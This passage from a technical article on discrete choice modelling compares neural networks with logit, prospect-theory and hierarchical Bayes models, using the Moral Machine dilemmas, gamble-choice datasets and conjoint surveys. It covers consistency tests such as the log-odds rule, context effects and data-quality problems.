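2. Check that the network predicts held-out choices better.
3. List the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Look for something these dilemmas have in common, and write it as a new feature.
5. Add the feature to the choice model, refit it, and repeat until the two models score about the same.

In the 2020 study, the choice model's largest error against the raw data shows why the researchers didn't rely on that data to correct the model. In this dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4% apparently chose to kill the humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers found 44 similar dilemmas with at least 50 answers each, and only 11.3% to 25.5% of people chose to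 kill the humans in those, so changing the choice model to fit the 99.4% would have made it worse.

A script or a fault in the records seems more likely than their explanation, noise, because chance could not turn a true share of about 17% into 99.4% among 649 people. Two other dilemmas look just as strange. In one, none of 1,124 people chose to kill the left-hand group, though the network predicted 44%. In the other, 0.1% of 890 people did, though the network predicted 27%.

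The formal argument does concern random noise. Let $f$ be the true share of people who choose one side, $y$ the observed share, $g$ the choice model's prediction and $\hat f$ the network's. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared gap between the data and the choice model is

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

The first term on the right is the error the analyst wants to find, and the noise is added to it. The gap between the network and the choice model has the same first term but different additions:

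$$E[(\hat f-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + 2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)] + E[(\hat f-f)^2]$$

So the network is the better guide when its additions are smaller than the noise:

$$2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)] + E[(\hat f-f)^2] < \sigma^2$$

If 100 people answer a dilemma in which the true share is 25%, the observed share will typically be about 4 points off. A network that is typically 3 points off, with errors unrelated to the choice model's, is then a better guide than the observed share. With 10,000 answers, the observed share is typically 0.4 points off, so it is the better guide.

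Nobody can check the inequality directly, because it contains the unknown $f$. The researchers assumed it held once the network predicted better than the choice model, which is a reasonable substitute but not the same condition. If the network and the choice model make the same mistake, the middle term is negative and the inequality is easier to satisfy, but comparing the two models won't reveal the mistake.

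The network sometimes predicted poorly. In one dilemma between old and young people, 52.3% of 5,758 respondents chose to kill the left-hand group, while the network predicted 40.3% and the choice model 63.5%. Sampling error on that many answers is under one point. Unless something else distorted the answers, the network was 12 points off, and adjusting the choice model to match it would have changed the choice model's prediction from too high to too low.

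### What the four rounds added

The dilemmas where the two models differed most had a clear pattern. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, a car is heading toward a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. Most respondents (77.9%) saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted 41.1% because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People evidently care much less about those rules when the choice is between a human and a pet.

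The researchers therefore added a feature for humans against animals. The next group of errors led them to add another for old against young, and they then completed the first round with the other four comparisons built into the website. In the second round, they added finer comparisons, such as doctors against other humans and criminals against animals. In the third and fourth, they combined the comparisons with swerving and the crossing signal. Some of these features describe the pair of groups rather than either group alone, so the final model no longer gives each group a fixed utility.

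It is unclear how much the network contributed to the first round. Awad and colleagues had designed the dilemmas around these six comparisons, so an analyst who had read about the design could have added them without training a network.

The researchers also tried a more standard search. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression with 1,562 terms, including two- and three-way interactions, and repeatedly dropped those whose 95% interval included zero. After 14 rounds, 181 terms remained, with an accuracy of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.819. This was barely better than the model with two penalties and slightly worse than the one with the six comparisons. The search could not have found a feature such as humans versus animals, which the researchers describe as at least a twenty-way interaction because it depends on every character in the dilemma.

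When the researchers gave the network the six comparisons as extra inputs, it did better on small samples but about the same on large ones. With enough data, the original network had apparently learned these comparisons from the character counts.

The final choice model has about 210 weights. The researchers call it entirely interpretable, and each feature has a plain meaning, but the weights are hard to interpret separately. For example, a dog has a value of 0.333 and a man 0.339, but people still prefer humans, and the model now represents that preference mostly through a separate humans-against-animals feature.

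### Three follow-up experiments

Features found by searching through a dataset can reflect chance patterns in it, so the researchers tested three of them on new people. They preregistered their predictions and recruited 2,086 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the first experiment, people chose between saving a human and saving a dog. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89% saved an ordinary man but 65% saved a criminal. Across 18 comparisons with a man, an old man or a homeless person, participants saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often, and all the differences were statistically significant.

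The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, people blamed a child less when the child was alone than when an adult was crossing too. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64% of people saved him instead of an old man. When each side also had an adult, 52% did. When the crossing was legal, 88% saved the boy with or without the adults. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant, and no difference appeared in seven of the eight comparisons where none was expected.

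However, the supplementary table for this experiment gives the differences in the opposite direction. As labelled, it shows that people saved the boy's side 71% of the time with an adult and 64% without. Perhaps the column headings are swapped. If they aren't, the experiment contradicts the pattern it was supposed to confirm, and the test used wouldn't reveal this because it detects a difference in either direction.

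The third experiment tested responses to dilemmas with no crossing signal. In the original data, people seemed to treat the absence of a signal as neutral when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as an illegal crossing when it was heading for a man or a large person. The new participants did the same, and all eight predictions held. When the car was heading for a man and there was no signal, 14% saved him instead of a woman, compared with an average of 25% for legal and illegal crossings.

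The first and third experiments are good evidence that a network can lead researchers to real interactions they hadn't thought of. But these interactions add little to prediction overall. The four rounds together raised accuracy by 1.2 points and AUC by 1.6.

### How much data the network needed

The network's lead also depended on a lot of data. Agrawal and colleagues trained the models on samples of different sizes. The choice models did well even on samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, and more data hardly improved them. The network did worse on small samples but kept improving as the samples grew. It overtook the choice models only when its performance levelled off, at more than 100,000 choices. A conjoint survey with 12 questions per person would need over 8,000 respondents to collect that many.

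The threshold would be different for other problems. A network with fewer inputs, or one built to treat both sides alike, might need fewer choices. This network had to learn from the data that a girl is worth the same on the left as on the right, which was built into the choice models.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) found something similar for choices between gambles, using answers to almost 10,000 problems. With all the data, an unconstrained network predicted the majority's choice in 84.8% of problems, compared with 82.3% for a version of prospect theory, a classic model in which people value money and judge probabilities subjectively. They then looked at where the theory did badly and wrote a model that switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities.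 This model reached 84.2% and needed less data than the network.

Analysts may be able to avoid collecting so many choices by using a network already trained on other data. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) used Centaur, a model trained on many behavioural experiments, instead of training a new network. It also replaced the manual search for patterns with a language model, which received the choices that Centaur predicted better than the choice model did, and rewrote the choice model's code.

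Binz and colleagues used a test close to a conjoint survey. Participants made 96 choices between two products, each with approving or disapproving ratings from four experts. The models were compared by AIC, which combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better). After five rounds of rewriting, the models had an average AIC of 80.7, against 72.5 for Centaur, and the best reached 71.7. Many of the best models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. The language model had seen some of the choices used for scoring, so a test on new participants would be more convincing.

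Borrowing a network trained on other data carries a risk, because its predictions reflect that data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* reports that networks trained on two different collections of gambles made systematically different predictions, with one predicting less extreme choice shares than the other for the same problems. Using either network to correct a choice model would carry the effects of that network's training data into the model.

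### How predictable the choices are

The final choice model and the network both reach 0.768, so either they have captured nearly everything predictable or they are missing the same things. To find out which, Agrawal and his co-authors scored a lookup table that predicts the majority answer to each dilemma. It had an accuracy of 0.804 and an AUC of 0.890.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use such a table to measure how much of the predictable variation a model captures. They define completeness as

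$$\frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

The summed character values are 72% complete, the model with two penalties is 84% complete, and the final model and the network are both 88% complete. These figures use a coin toss as the naive rule and 0.804 as the highest achievable accuracy.

But 0.804 is too high a ceiling because, as the researchers point out, they scored the table on the same answers they used to build it. If only one person answered a dilemma, the table predicts that answer perfectly. For an evenly balanced dilemma, the table is right 75% of the time on average with two answers and 62% with ten, although no method could predict new answers with more than 50% accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues instead build the table on one part of the data and test it on another, and they warn that this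 approach works only with many observations for each distinct case. It can't be used when the data are split by dilemma, because the table would have no entries for the test dilemmas.

The website's rules allow a rough estimate of the inflation. One dilemma in 13 was completely random, which accounts for about 1.2 million of the 15.2 million choices. Awad and colleagues count over 14 billion possible combinations of characters for these dilemmas, so perhaps a million of the choices were the only answer to their dilemma. The table gets all of those right. If the best possible rule would get only 80% of them right, this raises the ceiling by about 1.3 points.

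Dilemmas about more or fewer lives raise the estimated ceiling further. A quarter of them set four characters against the same four plus one more. These come in over a million versions but received only about 600,000 answers in total. The true ceiling is therefore probably below 0.79. If it were 0.785, the final choice model and the network would be 94% complete, leaving little room for improvement without information about the respondents.

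### Why did ConjointNet score higher?

A ceiling that low makes ConjointNet's accuracy of 0.789 difficult to explain. It is 2.1 points above the Princeton network's, and close to or above the best score any model could get from the dilemmas alone. The two networks' datasets differ by only 1,853 choices, which could change accuracy by about 0.01 points at most.

ConjointNet is a larger network, with about 35,000 weights in its first layer alone, so it might have found patterns that the smaller one missed. But Agrawal and colleagues tried various numbers of layers and units and found that most of their networks performed similarly. ConjointNet's encoder also reduces its input to two numbers before the choice network receives them, which can only lose information.

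Zhang and colleagues' data split may have made prediction easier. They don't say whether they split the data by dilemma or by individual answer. If they split it by answer, their network could have memorised how people answered many of the test dilemmas, including strange ones like the 99.4% dilemma. Even so, a network that perfectly remembered the training answers couldn't predict new answers more accurately than the true ceiling.

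They also tested the version of the network with the best validation accuracy. If the validation and test data were the same, this would inflate the score, but the effect should be tiny with over four million test choices.

The input size also doesn't match the list of variables. Zhang and colleagues list 42 input variables, which would need 252 columns at six levels each, but their encoder takes 276, enough for 46 variables. They don't say what the extra columns contain. If any of them carried information about the answer, the network could exceed the ceiling without predicting people any better. Running both networks and the final choice model on the same inputs, with the same split by dilemma, would show whether any of the 2.1 points is real.

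## What if no single utility function explains the choices?

The Moral Machine networks take both groups as one joint input, so they don't have to give either group a fixed utility. This helps them predict people's choices when those choices don't fit any single utility function. Comparing three options in pairs is enough to check whether the choices fit one.

### The log-odds test

In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the utility difference $V_A - V_B$. Adding the difference between B and C gives the difference between A and C, so the log-odds must add up too:

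$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} + \ln\frac{P(B \text{ over } C)}{P(C \text{ over } B)} = \ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } C)}{P(C \text{ over } A)}$$

Suppose 73% of people choose car A over car B, and 73% choose B over C. Each share corresponds to log-odds of about 1, so a logit model implies log-odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. (A probit model would give 89%.) If only 65% choose A over C, no set of utilities fits all three shares. The best-fitting logit model predicts 63%, 63% and 75%.

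A twin network always satisfies this rule, however many hidden units it has, because B's score cancels out of the sum. A concatenation network computes a separate probability for each pair, so it could fit 73%, 73% and 65% exactly. This difference in flexibility grows with the number of options, because there are more new pairs than new utilities with each added option.

In this example A still beats both other cars, so a twin network could predict the majority's choice in every pair and would do worse only on log loss. Now suppose that 35% choose A over C. Most people then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A concatenation network that learned these majorities would predict 70% of choices correctly across the three pairs, compared with 60% for the best possible ranking of the cars. The network predicts better, but it hasn't found better utilities, because no utilities fit these choices.

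Pooling different people's answers can also make the test fail. Suppose half the respondents have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for cars A, B and C, and the other half click at random. Each half fits the logit model. In the pooled data, 69% choose A over B, 69% choose B over C and 74% choose A over C, but under the logit model the first two shares imply 83% for the third. Pooled majorities can be circular even when every individual is consistent. If equal numbers of people rank the cars ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In such cases the analyst needs a model of how people differ, but each person can still have a fixed utility for each car.

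The test also needs many answers for each pair. With 100 answers per pair, shares of 73%, 73% and 65% deviate from the rule by about 3.6 standard errors, but with 20 answers they deviate by only 1.6. Conjoint surveys often spread their questions over too many pairs to get enough answers for each. An analyst can instead train a twin network and an antisymmetric joint network on the same choices and compare their log loss on held-out data.

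### Features that describe a pair

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* added features to its choice model, such as "humans against animals", that describe the two groups together. Such a feature can still fit the log-odds rule. If every group were entirely human or animal, the analyst could give each human group a fixed bonus, and subtracting one group's utility from the other's would reproduce the feature exactly.

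Mixed groups cause the problem, for example when the options are a man, a man with a dog, and a dog alone. If the feature applies only when one side is all human and the other all animal, it changes the log-odds for the man against the dog but not for the other two pairs. With a single utility function, the log-odds for the man against the dog must equal the sum of the log-odds for the man against the mixed group and the mixed group against the dog. They can't be equal unless the feature's weight is zero or something else offsets it.

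The age features allow a similar conflict. The researchers began with old against young, then split it into young against adult, adult against old, and young against old. If we ignore the values of the individual characters, a single utility function can explain the choices only if the first two weights add up to the third. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the model would save the young person over the old one 82% of the time, while the first two weights together imply 73%.

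Other findings from the same data are compatible with a fixed utility for each group. For example, people place extra blame on a child who crosses illegally with an adult. This interaction occurs within one group, so a twin network could represent it by giving the child and adult together a lower utility than the sum of their separate utilities.

Pairing seems to have small effects here. The six comparisons added in the first round improved prediction only slightly, and a fixed utility could have captured part of that gain. Training a twin network on the same dilemmas would show how large that part is.

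### Choices between gambles

In 2021, Peterson and colleagues made this kind of comparison for gambles. In each problem, participants chose between two gambles, each described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities, and they received a bonus based on one choice picked at random. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes the dataset, choices13k, which was collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The full set has 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems and excludes people who picked the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials. The 2021 analysis used 9,831 of these problems.

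Peterson and colleagues started with a tightly restricted network and relaxed the restrictions in steps. In expected utility theory, a gamble with payoffs $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ has the value

$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$$

and the network learns only the utility of money, $u$. Prospect theory replaces $p_i$ with a learned weight $\pi(p_i)$, since people may treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. The value-based model drops the sum and lets the network compute any function of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities, but still gives each gamble one value. It is a twin network. The context-dependent model is a concatenation network.

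The researchers trained each model on 90% of the problems, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Seror (2026) later retrained all these models on the same data in *A Random Rule Model*. The error in the table is Seror's mean squared difference between the predicted and observed share of people choosing a gamble. Preference accuracy, from the original paper, is the percentage of problems in which the model predicts the majority's choice.

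| Model | What a gamble's value depends on | Preference accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Learned utility of money, stated probabilities | 81.4% | 0.0222 |
| Prospect theory | Learned utility and probability weights | 82.3% | 0.0206 |
| Value-based | Anything about that gamble | Not reported | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | No separate value | 84.8% | 0.0134 |
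| Mixture of theories | Utility and weights chosen using both gambles | 84.2% | 0.0114 |

Dropping the assumption that each gamble has a single value reduced the error by 30%, almost twice as much as the two earlier steps combined. The network's advantage therefore comes much more from modeling the two gambles together than from modeling interactions within each one.

Peterson and colleagues then tested which parts of the context mattered. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble barely helped, but including the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot. Adding the probabilities helped only slightly more. Their mixture of theories therefore blends two utility functions, one of which gives losses extra weight. The blend depends mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs vary.

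When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the mixture does not use the outcomes' values and instead predicts a fixed, learned choice probability. These were among the problems where the simpler theories did worst compared with the context-dependent network.

Easy comparisons like these can break the log-odds rule even if people's values never change. Suppose 93% of people take a sure £11 over a sure £10, and they split evenly between the £10 and some gamble. The rule then implies that 93% would take the £11 over the gamble. But an extra pound probably wouldn't change that many people's choices, and 62% would be more plausible. People may value the £11 only slightly more than the £10 but find it easier to compare with the £10 than with the gamble.

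Careless answers have a similar effect. If 20% of answers are random, no gamble can be chosen more than 90% of the time, however much better it is. The context-dependent model can represent circular preferences, but its lower error doesn't show that people have them. Adding a rate of random answers to the value-based network would help separate the two explanations.

### What later studies found

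Later work gives noise a considerable role in explaining choices. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that choices13k participants' choices were consistently too close to fifty-fifty when one gamble clearly dominated the other. The paper also added structured decision noise to a network trained on laboratory choices, and the resulting model predicted choices13k better than the other models that had not trained on it.

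Seror's own model replaces utilities with ten rules for comparing gambles, such as looking at the worst outcomes or the most noticeable difference, plus one that always picks the left gamble and one that always picks the right. The weight on each rule varies with features of the pair, such as the difference in average payoff. The model's error was 0.0117, close to that of the mixture of theories. It also transferred well to a separate dataset, where the mixture did much worse.

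The two rules that ignore the gambles received 54% of the weight. Seror interprets this as inattention, but warns that these rules may also absorb errors that the other ten can't explain. A model of decision trees using summary statistics reached a lower error of 0.0096, so none of the models in the table predicted as accurately as possible.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched automatically for formulas that fit the same choices. One formula from the prospect theory family reached 82.4% preference accuracy, about the same as the neural version. The best formula kept prospect theory's way of transforming payoffs and probabilities but compared the two gambles asymmetrically, focusing on the advantages of each. Some of the context effect may therefore come from how people compare gambles, even if they value each one in much the same way across contexts.

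### When other options change the choice

Researchers have found other context effects in choices among three or more options. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, describe three of them, which can be illustrated with a cheap car A and a better but dearer car B:

- **Attraction:** adding a car that is slightly worse than B makes B more popular relative to A.
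- **Compromise:** adding a luxury car that costs far more makes B look like a reasonable middle choice.
- **Similarity:** adding a car much like B splits B's buyers but takes few from A.

Each effect changes the ratio between the shares of A and B, which would stay constant under fixed utilities with logit noise. Pfannschmidt and colleagues call a choice function context-dependent if it selects A and rejects B from one set of options but selects B and rejects A from another.

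To learn such functions, they let an option's score depend on the others in its set, $C$:

$$U(x, C) = U_0(x) + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} U_1(x, y)$$

Here $U_0$ is the option's own score, and $U_1(x,y)$ is how much the presence of $y$ helps $x$. Neural networks learn both functions. A second design learns a code for each option, averages the codes across the set, and uses that average when scoring each option.

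The paper's small numerical example also works as a log-odds test. In pairs, option a scores 0.5 more than b, b scores 0.6 more than c, and a and c tie. The logistic function converts these differences into probabilities of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.50. If each option had a fixed utility, the first two differences would add up to 1.1, and the probability of choosing a over c would be 0.75.

On tasks built to require context, the new networks did far better than RankNet, the twin network. One task was to pick out the points that no other point in the set beats on every measure. The score was F1, which combines how many of the model's selections are right with how many of the right options it selects, and runs from 0 to 1. On real data, the gains were much smaller:

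| Task | RankNet | Better context network |
|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten points (artificial) | 0.612 | 0.942 |
| Expedia hotel searches | 0.164 | 0.197 |
| Web documents, 2007 set | 0.427 | 0.462 |
| Web documents, 2008 set | 0.477 | 0.547 |

Pfannschmidt and colleagues conclude that the real datasets contain only limited context-dependence. A pairwise support vector machine, which also ignores context, scored 0.444 and 0.524 on the document sets, further reducing the advantage of the context-dependent models.

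*Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (2019) builds more psychology into the network. The network gives each option a utility, then subtracts a reference point that depends on the whole set. Falling below the reference point counts for more than rising above it by the same amount, as in theories of loss aversion. The network also learns how to weight several such evaluations in each set. The paper proves that this design includes seven earlier behavioural models as special cases.

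### The case for keeping one utility per option

Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Logit neural-network utility*, take the opposite approach. Their model is a twin network with logit noise, and they work out exactly which choices it can represent. There are four conditions:

1. **Positivity:** every option in a set has some chance of being chosen.
2. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same in every set that contains both.
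3. **Continuity:** a tiny change in an option can't make its choice probability jump.
4. **Weak local bi-invariance:** roughly, utility behaves like a straight line over small enough distances. Starting from two equally attractive options, a small step towards a better neighbour raises the choice probability by at least as much as an equal step towards a worse one.

The second condition leads to the log-odds test. When people choose among A, B and C, the ratio of A's probability to B's, multiplied by the ratio of B's to C's, equals the ratio of A's to C's. Under independence, each ratio stays the same when people see only the two options it compares.

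The fourth condition is local because a network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Expected utility theory requires a straight line everywhere, but people's choices violate this. For example, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 87% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $1.5 million and a 3% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $1.5 million to a 13% chance of $1 million. A kink near certainty lets the network fit both choices while still assigning each gamble a single utility.

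Hsieh and colleagues tested the model on a much smaller set of gambles, with 169 problems for training and 45 for testing. Standard forms of expected utility and prospect theory both had a mean squared error of 0.0198. The network chosen by cross-validation, which included special units for near-certain prizes and for losses, had an average error of 0.0174 over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0017. The best network without these units had an error of 0.0197, and adding layers to the chosen design raised its average error to 0.0203.

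Other researchers had predicted the same choices more accurately with decision trees and behavioural features. Hsieh and colleagues accept lower accuracy because the decision-tree models probably don't guarantee a consistent ordering of the gambles. They want the best predictions possible within a theory whose assumptions are explicit.

A fixed utility also lets a model predict choices from sets that weren't in the survey. If three cars have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the logit model predicts shares of 67%, 24% and 9% when all three are on sale. A concatenation network trained on pairs has no such rule for combining its predictions. In *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, Huch and Keane (2026) argue that without fixed utilities, it is difficult or impossible to reliably estimate how much consumers gain from a product or which rivals its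 buyers would switch to.

But those logit shares rely on the assumption that other options are irrelevant to the relative odds of choosing any two. Mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between people, relaxes this assumption for the pooled population but keeps it for each person. Huch and Keane keep one utility per option but let the errors of similar options be correlated. Unlike the neural networks in conjoint analysis, theirs is used to quickly approximate the choice probabilities that such a model implies. In data on household purchases of laundry detergent, they strongly rejected independent errors even after allowing for differences between households, and correlated errors materially changed the predicted switching between products.

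Correlated errors can also explain the earlier choice between £11 and £10. Whatever affects someone's view of one sure payment probably affects their view of the other too, so most of the error cancels when they compare the two. Suppose the £11 has a utility of 0.3, the £10 and the gamble each have a utility of 0, and the difference in errors follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 between the two sure payments and 1 between either payment and the gamble. The probabilities are then 93%, 50% and 62%, as in the example. So choices can fail the log-odds test even when every option has a fixed utility.

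This solution can't explain someone who reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. With normal errors centred on zero, a person chooses the option with the higher utility more than half the time, so their most frequent choices can't form a circle. To explain such choices, the analyst would need a model that scores pairs of options. Detecting this pattern would mean asking that person the same three questions many times, which a conjoint survey of about a dozen questions can't do.

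## How do networks compare with hierarchical Bayes on small surveys?

In the kidney survey, each patient answered eight questions, but the model has nine part-worths, so one patient's answers can't determine them all. Companies usually handle this with hierarchical Bayes (HB), which uses other respondents' answers too. The additive models in the Moral Machine comparisons gave everyone the same part-worths, so a network that beats them might still lose to HB.

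### The two-level model

The lower level of HB is the familiar logit model, except that each respondent $i$ has personal part-worths $\beta_i$:

$$P_i(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i \cdot (x_A - x_B)}}$$

The upper level describes how part-worths vary across the population, usually with a normal distribution:

$$\beta_i \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Here $\mu$ holds the average part-worths, and $\Sigma$ describes how much people differ and which tastes go together. If people who like large engines usually like sports suspension too, an answer about engines also shifts the estimate for suspension.

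The computer estimates both levels at once. In each round, it draws plausible part-worths for each person given the population distribution, then a plausible population distribution given everyone's part-worths. In a study of tyre preferences, Goeken, Kurz and Steiner ran 210,000 rounds, discarded the first 110,000 and kept every hundredth of the rest (*Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models*).

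The result is a compromise between a person's own answers and the population average. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the general formula, which is exact for ratings with normal errors and approximate for choices. For a single part-worth it becomes

$$\bar\beta_i = (1 - B)\,\hat\beta_i + B\mu, \qquad B = \frac{1}{1 + s^2 I}$$

where $\hat\beta_i$ is the estimate from the person's own answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the part-worth in the population, and $I$ is the amount of information in the answers.

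Suppose an automatic gearbox is worth 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One respondent sees pairs of cars that differ only in the gearbox and picks the automatic half the time, so the estimate from their answers alone is 0. Each answer adds 0.25 to $I$.

| Questions answered | Weight on the population average | HB estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

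The pull is also stronger when people differ less. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate after 12 questions would be 0.46. If the respondent had picked the automatic all 12 times, the estimate from their answers alone would be infinite, while the most probable value under HB (with the original standard deviation of 1) would be about 2.1. In a real survey, the same 12 answers are used to estimate every part-worth, so the pull on each one is usually stronger than in this example.

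Weakening the pull toward the group average makes the model fit a person's past answers better, but can make it predict new answers less accurately. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* reports a simulation in which models fitted to each person separately overfitted the data, while HB recovered the true part-worths well. Sawtooth Software, which sells HB software, makes the same point in the title of *With HB, the Goal Is NOT to Maximize Individual-Level Fit (RLH)*. Its software lets the analyst adjust the strength of the pull through a setting called the prior variance.

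In *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis*, Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2023) found that standard HB was highly robust in simulations with distinct segments, although its normal distribution seems poorly suited to a market with two groups of opposite tastes and few people in between. A finite mixture model instead sorts people into segments, but it allows no differences within a segment (Chen et al., 2017, *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*). More flexible versions of HB combine several normal distributions. Goeken et al. also cite a comparison on eleven real conjoint datasets, in which the most flexible version predicted best and standard HB came second on average. Kurz works at bms, a market research firm that runs conjoint studies.

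### Penalties and support vector machines

An analyst can get much the same pull without Bayesian statistics. Liu and Zhang credit Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007) with showing that the HB estimate is equivalent to a regression with a penalty for moving away from the population mean. For choices, with the population mean $\mu$ and a common standard deviation $s$ held fixed, the analyst would minimise

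$$-\sum_i\sum_t \ln P_{it} + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \lVert\beta_i - \mu\rVert^2$$

where $P_{it}$ is the probability that the model gives to person $i$'s choice in question $t$. The first part is the log loss from ordinary training, added up instead of averaged. The second part penalises unusual part-worths, more heavily when people in the population differ little.

Penalties came to conjoint analysis partly through support vector machines, an older machine learning method. In place of log loss, a support vector machine uses

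$$\sum_t \max\big(0,\ 1 - (V_{\text{chosen}} - V_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A choice adds nothing to the loss once the chosen car's utility is at least 1 higher than the other's. If the difference is only 0.5, the choice adds 0.5. The second term keeps the weights small.

The method can also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two options are, to include interactions without listing them. Using the kernel $(1 + k)^2$, for example, where $k$ is the number of attribute levels that two cars share, is equivalent to fitting weights for every level and every pair of levels. Unlike a network's hidden units, the kernel fixes in advance which combinations the model can use. Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia's *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation* (2005) is an early paper in this line of work. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) cites it and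 another paper, which uses support vector machines to select features for conjoint analysis.

### Why a more flexible network can predict worse

Suppose half of all buyers value an automatic gearbox at +2 and the other half at −2. When two cars differ only in the gearbox, an analyst who knew which group a buyer belonged to could predict 88% of their choices correctly. Hierarchical Bayes would approach this accuracy after the buyer answered a few such questions. A twin network trained on all buyers' pooled choices would give each car a 50% chance of being chosen, however many hidden layers it had, because its input describes the cars but not the buyer.

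Additive HB has the opposite weakness. It could predict no better than chance for buyers who want either sports suspension or a third row of seats but not both, because they all share an interaction that personal part-worths can't represent. So which model predicts better depends on whether the differences between people's tastes are larger than the additive model's errors about each person's tastes.

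The comparison also depends on whether the models are tested on people who have already answered some questions. HB's advantage comes from using those earlier answers. For someone who has answered none, it can only average over the population, much as a pooled network does.

### Telling a network who is choosing

One remedy is to give the network each respondent's traits, such as age and income. The network can use these as inputs alongside the car's attributes, or turn them into a set of part-worths, as Han and colleagues' TasteNet does. But two people with the same recorded traits then get the same predictions, even if one of them always picks automatics. HB can use traits without this drawback. In the version Goeken and colleagues fitted to the tyre data, traits shift a person's expected part-worths, and the person's answers determine how far their part-worths differ from those expected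 values.

Another remedy is to give each respondent a personal code, a short list of numbers that the network learns along with its weights. The utility becomes $v(x, c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the code for person $i$. If $v$ were additive and the codes were the part-worths, a penalty on unusual codes would give the formula above. With hidden layers, the network can represent both personal tastes and interactions. But a dozen answers are only enough to estimate a short code, and the network has no code for a new respondent until that person answers some questions.

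A network can also estimate part-worths from survey answers. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, tried this on a survey about digital cameras in which each person answered 16 questions. They drew part-worths from an assumed population, simulated the answers people with those part-worths would give, and trained a network to recover the part-worths from the answers. Given a real person's answers, the network outputs a likely value and a margin of error for each part-worth.

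One version kept the assumed population fixed, while the other updated it in rounds by averaging the network's estimates for the real respondents, simulating new people from that average, and retraining. Shen and colleagues tested both on each person's last four answers. The fixed version had the lowest log loss when the network was given only a few earlier answers, and the updated version had the lowest when the network was given 9 to 12. Fitting each person separately did poorly when there were few answers.

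This suggests that learning about the population helps in a conjoint survey of ordinary length. It provides little evidence about networks as utility functions, because the utilities in this study are still additive and the network only estimates them. Shen and colleagues did not include standard HB in the comparison, although the camera data come with a widely used software package for it.

### A simulation with known utilities

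Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design*, compared a network with additive models when the true utilities were known. Their simulated products had ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible products, and each simulated respondent made ten choices between pairs. The goal was to find the one product with the highest average utility. The researchers used three kinds of true utility:

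- **Additive:** each person's part-worths vary around the population averages, which themselves vary around 1.
- **Pairwise:** the same part-worths, plus an interaction between −2 and 0 for each of the 45 pairs of features.
- **Complex:** a previously trained neural network supplies the utilities, including interactions among three or more features. As the formula is written, everyone has the same utilities.

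The researchers compared four methods. The logistic model estimated one set of part-worths for everyone. The HB model let part-worths vary by person, but the researchers used only its estimate of the population average. For both models, the recommended product had every feature whose estimated part-worth was positive. The neural network had two hidden layers and was trained on pooled data from all respondents. It was used to score all 1,024 products and find the best.

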